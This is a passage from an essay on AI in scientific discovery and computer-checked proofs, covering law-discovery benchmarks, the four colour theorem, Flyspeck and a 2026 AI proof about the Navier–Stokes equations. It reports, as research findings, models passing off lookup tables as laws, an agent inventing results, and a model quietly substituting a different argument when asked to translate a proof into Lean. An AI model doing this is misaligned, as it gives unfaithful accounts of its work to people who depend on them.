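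*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one setting, the models proposed formulas for existing scientific data. GPT-6 had the highest average score for fit, 51%, where 50% meant matching the best published formula. In the other setting, the researchers hid a new variant of a published law in a simulator, and the models chose which measurements to take. Finding only the published part earned half marks. GPT-6 averaged 72%, GPT-5.5 58% and the much older GPT-4o-mini 33%, so models are quickly getting better at recovering new structure.

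Huang and colleagues also checked whether each formula made scientific sense, for example whether it respected physical limits. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. In nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance, a sharp peak in the response at a certain energy, that does not exist. Some models also submitted the equivalent of a lookup table, or a formula with far too many fitted constants, as a law. The checks found this in up to 9% of one model's submissions and in under 1% of GPT-6's.

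The weaker models often found good formulas but submitted worse ones. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) got their best results when the language model chose only the variables, operations and depth of the search, and numerical tests determined which formulas were kept. Those tests can correct a model's poor judgement about fit, but they would not have removed the false resonance, because it fitted the data well.

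The written explanation around a formula needs checking too. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined failed attempts by an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On NewtonBench, the most common fault was a claim that the agent's own data did not support, such as a misread or invented result. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent kept its hypothesis despite recognising evidence against it. Making the agent keep an explicit record of hypotheses and the evidence for and against each reduced both faults. Such a record also gives a human reader something to check besides the final formula.

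In nearly all of these tests, researchers chose or built the problems to have a compact formula as the answer. Huang and colleagues, for instance, accepted a problem only if a published paper already gave an established formula for it. We can therefore learn little from the results about subjects like the living cell, which may have no compact formula.

### Accurate predictions without a law

The planetary network that Vafa and colleagues trained is the clearest failure to get a law out of an accurate predictor. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, but one of the formulas that PySR extracted from its force predictions makes the force proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where r is the distance and m₁ is one of the masses. This formula is easy to read and calculate with, but it corresponds to nothing in physics. PySR would return a short formula for almost any set of numbers, so a readable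 formula is not evidence that the network contains a law.

The researchers also tested the network without looking for a formula. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next, so the researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. They briefly trained the network on each and looked at how it generalized to new cases. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. It had apparently learned a collection of shortcuts that each worked for some orbits.

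A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests how this can happen. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. If two positions lead to the same prediction, training on prediction does little to make the network distinguish them. A theory has to distinguish them, however, because they may lead to different results later or give different answers to another question.

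Liu and colleagues showed that different training can bring a network closer to Newton's force, and others have recovered the law itself. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Pablo Lemos and others (2023), who extracted Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but only after building Newton's laws of motion into its design. According to *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), the same kind of program has recovered an equation for the orbit of Mars from Kepler's tables, but such methods still need experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates. In each case, people already knew the law and supplied part of the structure that made it easy to find.

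Scientists have also put new machine-found formulas to use. Climate models divide the ocean into blocks too large to show eddies, the swirling currents that carry much of the ocean's energy, so they need a rule for the eddies' combined effect. In 2020, the oceanographers Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton had a program select terms for such a rule using data from a detailed simulation. The program produced a short equation, based on how the larger current rotates and deforms, that oceanographers could interpret physically. Other researchers have since added the equation to MOM6, an ocean model used in climate research. The equation is a useful approximation rather than a fundamental law. A neural network that Zanna and Bolton trained for the same purpose reproduced the detailed simulation better, but not with a rule that people could understand.

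Biologists, however, routinely use AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein structures to plan experiments and search for drugs, even without a theory of folding. A public database holds more than 200 million of these predictions. Kaiser and colleagues quote the biochemist Alan Fersht, who calls working out the folding pathway "a different type of challenge" from predicting the final structure. They adopt a comparison of such systems to microscopes, which reveal facts without explaining them, and list similar uses in weather and climate research, searching for new crystals and predicting when materials will fail.

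An AI model is comparable to a microscope as long as someone can check what it reveals. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with AlphaFold 2's prediction, and biologists came to trust the model through many such comparisons. But if a prediction is wrong, there is no written theory in which to look for the mistake, so nobody can tell from that one error which other proteins the model gets wrong for the same reason.

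### Why no kernel can certify a law of nature

One premise of the short formal proof about planetary orbits was that the Sun's pull falls off with the square of the distance. No kernel can establish that premise. Only observations can support it, and they do so by degrees. Kaiser and colleagues explain that observations can never prove a theory, because every theory assumes that the world will behave tomorrow, or somewhere else, as it does here today, and no data can prove this assumption. Observations can still refute a theory.

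A formula may also be wrong in cases that nobody has observed. The student's formula c₀√L would pass every test on gently swinging pendulums. A pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18% longer to swing back and forth, but none of the formulas in the table includes the width of the swing, because the student never varied it. Even a perfect search could not recover this effect from those data. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) points out that the first AI scientist systems did not test whether they had stopped improving because they proposed poor theories or because the data lacked the answer. Someone who has derived the pendulum formula from Newton's laws knows that the derivation assumes small swings, and so expects the formula to be inaccurate for wide swings even without having observed one.

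Cham and colleagues measured how often standard error margins fail in this way. They gave each formula a margin that should contain the true value 90% of the time. It generally did within the range of the original data, but often didn't beyond it. Using a posterior mixture, which weights the competing formulas by the strength of the evidence, hardly helped because one formula usually had nearly all the weight. They got considerably better results by keeping up to 24 formulas, giving about eight of them real influence, and widening the margin wherever these disagreed. However, this method can't detect an error that all the formulas share, such as ignoring the width of the swing.

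Two lessons from formal proofs carry over to empirical theories. First, people need not trust whatever produced a result if they can test it independently. Fresh data can test a law much as a kernel checks a proof, provided the program had no access to the data during its search. Second, someone has to make sure the result is about the right thing. Just as people review the formal statement of a theorem, they need to check that each variable in a law stands for what its name suggests. Huang and colleagues, for example, had people check by hand how the variables in each paper matched the columns of data.

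A proof is final, but a law found in data may need testing again when conditions change, as a law of ocean currents might when the climate changes. On the other hand, an empirical theory can remain useful despite some error. Engineers still use Newton's law of gravitation although astronomers know exactly where it goes wrong, whereas one invalid step can leave a theorem unproved.

Losing readability also has different consequences for theories of nature than for proofs. Once a kernel has accepted a proof, the theorem is established whether or not people can read the proof. But if two theories of nature are equally accurate, the readable one gives people more ways to find a mistake, such as noticing a resonance that should not exist or an assumption that fails for wide swings. As the Hindustan Times observed in November 2026, medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean,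 so software cannot certify an answer there that nobody can explain. People can manage without an explanation when they can check predictions quickly and mistakes do little harm, as with tomorrow's weather. They have much less to go on when a model predicts a drug's effects after twenty years of use, because nobody can check the prediction until the first patients have taken the drug for that long.

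## What did the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture show about checking without understanding?

Mathematicians can check the four colour theorem but cannot fully explain it. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border differ, provided each country is a single piece. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of 1,200 hours of computer time. In 1998, Thomas Hales used a computer to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and the referees gave up before they had confirmed all of the proof.

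### How to rule out a smallest counterexample

The strategy of Appel and Haken's proof fits on a page. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. The proof shows that this smallest map must contain at least one of about 1,500 arrangements of countries but cannot contain any of them, so no map needs five colours.

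The easiest case is a country with three neighbours. A smallest counterexample, meaning a map with as few countries as possible that can't be coloured with four colours, cannot contain such a country. If it did, the rest of the map could be coloured with four colours, because it has fewer countries. The three neighbours would use at most three of those colours, leaving at least one for the country itself, so four colours would be enough for the whole map.

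A country with four neighbours requires a trick that Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published in 1879. Suppose the neighbours are, in order, red, blue, green and yellow. The red neighbour forms a chain with every country that can be reached from it through red and green countries only. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and makes red available for the country in the middle. If the chain does include the green neighbour, the chain and the middle country form a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of blue and yellow countries starting at the blue neighbour then cannot reach the yellow one, so swapping the colours in that chain makes blue available.

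Kempe believed that two such swaps would free a colour for a country with five neighbours. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood showed that one swap can break up the chain the other depends on.

Appel and Haken got round this problem by looking at larger groups of countries, called configurations. Roughly, a configuration is reducible if every four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, either directly or after swapping some colours. The best-known example is the Birkhoff diamond, four five-sided countries inside a ring of six others. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend directly and 15 after swaps. A ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 such colourings. The historian of mathematics Robin Wilson reports Appel and Haken's estimate that one person would need about five years of full-time work to check the computer's output for a single difficult configuration.

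The list of configurations must also be unavoidable, meaning that every possible smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. To establish this, give each country a charge equal to 6 minus its number of sides. A five-sided country has a charge of 1, a six-sided country 0 and a seven-sided country −1. A smallest counterexample has no countries with fewer than five sides, so only the five-sided ones start with a positive charge. Let C be the number of countries, E the number of borders and V the number of points where borders meet. Euler's formula is C + V = E + 2. Kempe's successors could assume that exactly three borders meet at each point, so V = 2E/3 and C = E/3 + 2. Each border is a side of two countries, so the total charge is

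6C − 2E = (2E + 12) − 2E = 12

Moving charge between countries keeps the total at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. For example, each five-sided country could give a fifth of a unit to every neighbour with seven or more sides. It then has charge left only if it has a neighbour with five or six sides. A seven-sided country becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five sides, and two of those must be adjacent. An eight-sided country starts at −2 and can gain at most 8/5, and larger countries are even further from becoming positive. So every candidate map contains either two adjacent five-sided countries or a five-sided country next to a six-sided one.

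Those two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible, so the set can't be used to prove the four colour theorem. In their 1977 *Scientific American* article, Appel and Haken say they changed their rules for moving charge about 500 times, until every configuration in the resulting set was reducible. They analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and their computers tested more than 2,000 configurations.

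### From 1,936 configurations to 633

Published accounts disagree about the number of configurations, largely because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. According to Wilson, their preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. They then removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones, which left 1,482 in the version published in 1977, and they later cut the list to 1,405. Some accounts, including the blog post *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, give 1,834. That may be an intermediate count, but neither Wilson nor Appel and Haken mention it.

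One invalid step can make a whole proof fail, but the four colour proof was very tolerant of small mistakes because faulty parts could be replaced. In a talk recalled in *the four color theorem* (2009), Haken said that if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find another to replace it. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, mostly misprints. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. In the early 1980s, a German engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found another mistake, which took Haken two weeks to correct.

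Many mathematicians distrusted the computer's part in the proof of the four colour theorem, but others worried more about the part done by hand. In *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), Secco and Pereira report Appel's recollection that, at an early talk about the proof, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

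The journal's referees checked the rules for moving charge from Appel and Haken's notes and wrote their own program to check reducibility. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas were still concerned that nobody had independently checked the whole of the manual part. They tried to read it, gave up after a week, and spent a year producing their own proof. They describe it as "still using a computer" but simpler in several respects. It has 633 configurations and 32 rules, while the original had 487 rules. Computers check both parts, and anyone can rerun the programs at home in a few hours.

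People still had to confirm that the programs did what the mathematical argument required. The computer scientist Georges Gonthier removed this step in 2005 by putting the whole proof, programs included, into the proof assistant Coq, which checked it. *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* describes the result, which uses the same 633 configurations and has about 60,000 lines. Gonthier invites people to read them "for insight or even entertainment", but adds that many of his proofs look more like scripts for testing software than mathematical arguments. Formalising the proof made it more certain but probably harder to read.

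### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem forced mathematicians to change their idea of proof. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument as follows:

1. A proof has to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable, which means that someone could in principle write it out as a series of purely logical steps.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because a lifetime is too short to verify all the calculations.
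3. Mathematicians must therefore rely on computers, and their confidence in computers comes from experience of how the machines behave.
4. Mathematicians thus know the theorem partly by experiment, with the risk of error that this involves, and the concept of proof has to change to allow for it.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They prefer a later distinction by the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Anyone who has followed the reasoning about a smallest counterexample can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the four colour theorem. But nobody can confirm unaided that the 1,482 configurations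 are such a set.

### Replies about certainty and replies about understanding

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. He argued that if a computer uses the same methods as mathematicians, it produces a proof in the ordinary sense. Worries about errors concern whether the proof is correct, and they can arise with any long proof. Teller added that a mathematician's difficult proof is still the same kind of thing when a reader cannot follow it.

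Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical element but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on experience of how reliably people do arithmetic. Kempe's proof supports them. It was short enough for anyone to survey, yet mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before finding that it was wrong.

The philosopher Tyler Burge offered a different defence in 1998. He held that people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that this can apply even when the source is a computer. On his view, experience may help people understand the message without being part of what justifies their belief, so mathematicians can know the theorem independently of experiment. This view is controversial even among philosophers who agree with his conclusion about computer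 proofs.

In 2007, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord distinguished searching for a proof from checking it. A search may involve a great deal of specially written software, but nobody needs to trust that software if it produces a proof that a small, fixed program can check. Mathematicians had to trust Appel and Haken's programs because those programs were part of the argument. With Gonthier's version, they need to trust Coq, which they also use for thousands of unrelated proofs.

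Arkoudas and Bringsjord's reply does the most to answer the worry about certainty, because it changes what people have to trust. Teller and Burge show at most that relying on a computer need not turn mathematics into an experimental science, which wouldn't help if the program had a bug. The logician Dag Prawitz takes a middle position, agreeing with Tymoczko that mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience but adding that a computer's report of a proof may be more trustworthy than a person's.

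Ted Swart, who had been working on the four colour problem himself, addressed the worries about both certainty and understanding. He pointed out that people get tired and make slips, while computers do not get tired. He also argued that if this proof is not explanatory, then no proof by exhaustion is. Such a proof reduces the theorem to a list of cases, shows that the list is complete and checks each case.

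A much smaller example illustrates his point. The last digit of a number determines the last digit of its square, so we can prove that no square number ends in 2 by squaring the ten digits. The results end in 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1. Anyone can survey this proof in half a minute, but it does little to explain why 2 is missing. So even a very short proof by cases may fail to explain its result. This reply still doesn't supply the missing explanation.

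The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer appears as "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof of the four colour theorem gives no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. A formal proof cannot answer this objection, since it confirms the same list of configurations.

People who worked on the four colour problem developed some understanding that is not part of the proof. Heinrich Heesch, who invented the method of moving charge, could judge by looking at a configuration whether it was reducible, and he was right at least 80% of the time. He also described three features that seemed to prevent a configuration from being reducible. Nobody has proved that they always do, but no one has found a reducible configuration with any of them, and Appel and Haken saved a great deal of computing time by avoiding them. Heesch understood part of the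 subject by de Regt's test, which is whether scientists can recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation. He would have had to teach that skill to others directly, because readers would not find it in the 1,482 reducibility checks.

### The Kepler conjecture and the referees

In 1611, Johannes Kepler suggested that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. This is hard to prove because spheres can be arranged in infinitely many ways, and some small clusters are denser than 74% even though they can't be repeated throughout space. In 1953, the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth outlined how one might reduce the problem to a finite calculation and suggested that computers might eventually do it.

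Hales completed such a reduction in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. His argument resembles Appel and Haken's. He gave each cluster of spheres a score that depended on the positions of nearby spheres, and showed that a packing denser than Kepler's would have to contain a cluster whose score was too high. Any such cluster would match one of about 5,000 patterns of neighbours. He used a computer to rule out the patterns one by one.

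To rule out a pattern, the computer had to show that every cluster with that pattern had a low enough score. The exact geometry was too complicated, so Hales replaced it with simpler, linear conditions that every such cluster must satisfy. Finding the highest score under linear conditions is a standard problem called a linear program, and the proof used about 100,000 of them. If the highest score under these conditions was low enough, Hales could discard the pattern.

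The linear conditions depended on many inequalities about distances and angles. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so it can get a close comparison wrong. Hales used interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity. For example, if x is between 1.4 and 1.5, then x² is between 1.96 and 2.25, so the computer can prove that x² is less than 2.3 without knowing x exactly.

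Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The journal appointed twelve referees, led by Fejes Tóth's son Gábor. After about four years, they reported that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published a shorter version of the proof in 2005.

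The 99% was a judgement by experts, not a calculation. That much certainty would be excellent for a theory of nature, but mathematicians build theorems on one another. If an argument relied on a hundred independent results, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 37%.

### Flyspeck

Hales announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof instead. He called the project Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler", and estimated that it would take one person about twenty years. At the time, few mathematicians were interested in proof assistants. An article in *Science* counted Hales among a very small minority who had learned to use them, and quoted the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk as saying that mathematicians "don't believe it".

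Hales first had to write a more orderly version of the proof for human readers. This version, published in 2012 as the book *Dense Sphere Packings*, used a simpler way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had proposed. The team then translated it into two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. They divided several hundred inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time to check.

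The team finished the formal proof on 10 August 2014, after more than eleven years. Hales and 21 co-authors described the work in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, published in 2017. The formal proof resolved the referees' doubts about the calculations, although nobody had read all the calculations. People still had to spend years rewriting the argument so that software could check it, and to do this they had to understand it, at least one part at a time.

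### What people still have to trust

An error in a proof assistant's kernel could let a false theorem through. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code, so specialists can read all of it. They also have to trust that the logic it applies is free of contradictions, because in standard logic anything can be proved from a contradiction.

The kernel runs on ordinary hardware and software. Gonthier lists the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that turned Coq's code into a program. A fault in any of these could in principle affect the result, but people use all of them for many other tasks and would probably notice it. They can also repeat the check on a different machine. Coq can record a proof's logical steps in detail, and a second program written by other people could check that record.

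Ordinary mathematical understanding matters most for the formal statement. For the four colour theorem, Gonthier says that a reader needs to understand roughly 30 lines of definitions about maps and another 200 or so about the real numbers. These lines make up about 0.4% of the whole proof, but each one matters. If the definition of a map let every country consist of two separate pieces, some maps would need as many as twelve colours. A correct kernel would reject any proof that four colours are enough for such maps, so somebody would notice that mistake.

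A mistake in a definition is more dangerous when it makes the theorem easier to prove. Suppose the definition counted countries as neighbours only if they shared a straight piece of border. Coq would accept a proof that four colours are enough, because the true theorem implies this weaker one. But two countries separated by a winding river could then have the same colour. To catch the mistake, a reader would have to know what a map is and notice that the definition doesn't match.

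Flyspeck left one more connection for people to check. The team used Isabelle to prove that the list of possible patterns is complete and HOL Light for most of the rest. The final theorem in HOL Light assumes that the list is complete, so people have to trust that the statement proved in Isabelle means the same as that assumption.

These remaining checks are small compared with reading the whole proof. But mathematicians don't always consider a formal proof worth the effort. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time Coloring*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) used C++ programs to examine more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods. They sorted these into a manageable number of groups, each small enough to analyse, and a 256-core computer finished all the checks within a couple of hours. They argue that a formal proof would require an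 accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries, and that the calculation is too large to do without such an efficient language. Instead, they expect people to read the argument and the programs and leave the cases to the computer. They also had the AI system Gemini check their work, but they say this doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

### Half a page and 200 terabytes

Machine-made proofs can vary enormously in length, and *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* gives two extremes. In 1996, a program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture in algebra with a half-page proof. Its substitutions were so strange that nobody had found them in about sixty years, but a person could follow each step. Twenty years later, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with a 200-terabyte proof, the longest ever at the time.

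A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a person or a simple program can confirm it just by testing every triple in a suitable colouring. It is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

To establish the second result, the computer had to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million parts and gave each to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. If there are none, the solver can output a proof of this, which a separate program can check. Someone who read 1,500 characters a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 700,000 years to read the 200-terabyte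 proof. A short program can generate the whole proof, so the proof has a small description length, but as far as anyone knows it is deep in Bennett's sense.

A mathematician can explain why the checks would prove the four colour theorem, and can also explain why eliminating every colouring is enough here. But nothing in the 200 terabytes gives a reason why the limit is 7,824 and not some other number. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) observes that most facts obtained by calculation, such as the millionth digit of π, probably have no short proof, and that few of them have important consequences. One that does is the 1989 result, found by computer search, that there is no projective plane of order 10, a highly regular arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines. The result matters for combinatorics, but it still has no proof that a person could survey.

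Heule soon broke his own record with a two-petabyte proof, published in 2017, about splitting whole numbers into five groups. It was ten times as long as the earlier proof, and a formally verified program checked it. The length of a proof is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to certainty, as long as somebody can pay for the storage and computing time.

### Fifty years without a readable proof

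The four colour theorem has become more certain, but its proof has become only somewhat simpler. Robertson and colleagues reduced the number of configurations by more than half. Later mathematicians used more because they had other goals. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, used 2,822 so that he could use only the kind that is easiest to check. Inoue and colleagues, who use more than 8,200, note that every correct proof so far has relied on a computer. *four and more colors of mathematics* (2023) still lists a proof without a computer search as an open problem.

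The longer lists have brought some understanding. Earlier proofs showed only that every map contains at least one reducible configuration or short ring of countries that allows a similar simplification. Inoue and colleagues show that the number of separate places where one can simplify a map grows in proportion to the map's size, and that these places occur even in large regions where the charge balances to zero. Stewart's coincidence looks less monstrous as a result, because if reducible configurations occur almost everywhere, it is less surprising that no map can avoid them all.

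Their result also makes colouring faster. The method from Appel and Haken's proof takes a number of steps proportional to n⁴ for a map with n countries. Robertson and colleagues reduced this to n², and Inoue and colleagues to n log n. Wilson calculates that a computer performing a million steps per second would take over eleven days to colour a map of 1,000 countries with n⁴ steps, but one second with n². With n log n steps, it would take about a hundredth of a second, ignoring constant factors. So mathematicians have learned a lot about how to colour maps without finding a short reason why four colours are enough.

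The four colour theorem may not have a short proof. Appel and Haken point out that, according to results in logic from the 1930s, some theorems with short statements have no proof short enough to write down in a reasonable time. Nobody knows whether the four colour theorem is one of them. But Edward Moore constructed a map in which every known reducible configuration has a ring of at least twelve countries, and a ring of twelve has 22,144 colourings. Wilson concludes that a hand proof along the lines of Appel and Haken's is almost certainly unattainable, and that a readable proof would require new ideas.

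The proof of the Kepler conjecture also became more orderly, thanks to Marchal's simplification, but it still needs a computer to rule out thousands of patterns. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions with a proof of just over twenty pages. Her method cannot give the exact answer in three dimensions. People can picture stacked oranges but not eight-dimensional spheres, yet of the two problems only the eight-dimensional one has a proof that people can read. It is therefore hard to predict from a question whether its answer will be comprehensible.

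The mathematicians involved have drawn different lessons. Appel and Haken concluded that there are limits to what theory alone can achieve, and that some important theorems may have only computer proofs. Robertson and colleagues came to trust computers more than people to do long calculations. Thomas had helped to prove the four colour theorem, but wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was "not yet fully understood". Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, saw "a hint of defeat" in Appel and Haken's triumph because a computer had done the proof for them. He hoped that his own methods would be most useful for checking software.

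Soon after the 1976 proof, the head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, since nobody could be the first to solve it, and that a satisfactory proof might never appear. Robertson, Gonthier and Inoue did work on it, so he was wrong about the first part, but a satisfactory proof has still not appeared. When AI systems began to publish long proofs of other famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, mathematicians were already used to accepting results without a satisfactory proof, but only a few per decade.

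## What happened when AI systems published proofs that experts could not follow?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's proof shows that a flow can break down if a smooth force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the same day that the Lean check made mathematicians confident of the result.

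### Ten thousand agents and 166 pages

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company got the proof. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and they assigned groups of AI agents to all the open ones. The agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. The researchers gave this solution to the Navier–Stokes groups and passed useful ideas from one group to another. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version in another 17 hours, whereas people had taken more than eleven years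 to produce a computer-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Two weeks later, the mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, confirmed that the Lean code compiled and said there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct. But he said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before people could learn much from it.

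### How the proof makes a fluid break down

The equations for the fluid's velocity u are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇π = f

where π is the pressure, ν the viscosity and f a force from outside. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's construction defines the force as whatever remains when the chosen flow is put into the left-hand side. Anyone can find a force for a given flow in this way. The difficulty is to choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth.

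A much simpler equation shows how this is possible. Suppose a quantity v obeys dv/dt − v² = f, where f is the force, and take v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. At time 0.99, dv/dt and v² are both 10,000. Both keep growing, but they always cancel, so f stays at zero. With v = 2/(1 − t), the two terms would be 20,000 and 40,000 at time 0.99, and the force would become infinite too.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the energy can stay finite. For example, if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the core's energy halves.

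*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) describes how the large terms cancel. The construction starts with a vortex that is symmetric about an axis and nearly keeps its shape as it shrinks, then adds a series of small corrections, which leave two error terms. One fades faster than any power of the time remaining before the breakdown, so it is negligible. The other, called the stress, may be large, so the construction adds rapid pulses to the flow to cancel it. The pulses average to zero, but the equations multiply the velocity by itself, and the square of a pulse does not average to zero. (The average of sin x is zero, while the average of sin² x is ½.) The pulses therefore have a steady net effect, which cancels the stress when the pulses are chosen correctly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, which followed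 in November 2026, covers this step.

Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but by the end of September they had made the first half of OpenAI's argument readable. The paper on asymptotically axisymmetric solutions, also from September, builds on the construction to study similar flows under analytic forces. The values of an analytic force in any small region determine it everywhere, so if it is zero outside a bounded region, it is zero everywhere. The paper observes that OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, because it is nonzero only within a bounded region. So within weeks, a few specialists understood the construction well enough to reason about cases it did not cover, even though most mathematicians had learned nothing from the manuscript.

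### A certificate for a different argument

Lean had not checked all 166 pages of the manuscript. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the manuscript with the Lean code and finds that the two do not match.

When an AI model translates a proof into Lean, a proof assistant, it can replace a faulty argument with a correct one, so Lean may accept a true theorem even though the user's original proof is wrong. In one small example, GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The model returned a proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it.

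One lemma in OpenAI's manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of one function using bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version needs m + 5. This mismatch probably does no harm. The written argument adds up terms that shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound anyway. A more serious mismatch involves an estimate for the pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument, and the written bound does not obviously follow from the Lean one.

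Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI answered that its models may have produced two different proofs. That is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean code while a different model had found the proof, and code can compile without following the original argument.

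The certificate therefore covers the final theorem, provided that the formal statement is right, but not the prose beside it. Mathematicians often reuse one lemma or technique from a proof, and someone who took the four-derivative bound from the manuscript would have to check it themselves. Someone who reads the manuscript to learn why fluids can break down is also relying on an argument that only people can vouch for.

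Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem. Their theorem covers every possible text, including very ambiguous ones, and it means that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of whatever it is given. It doesn't prevent a specialist from comparing one manuscript with its Lean code.

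### The release of 6 October

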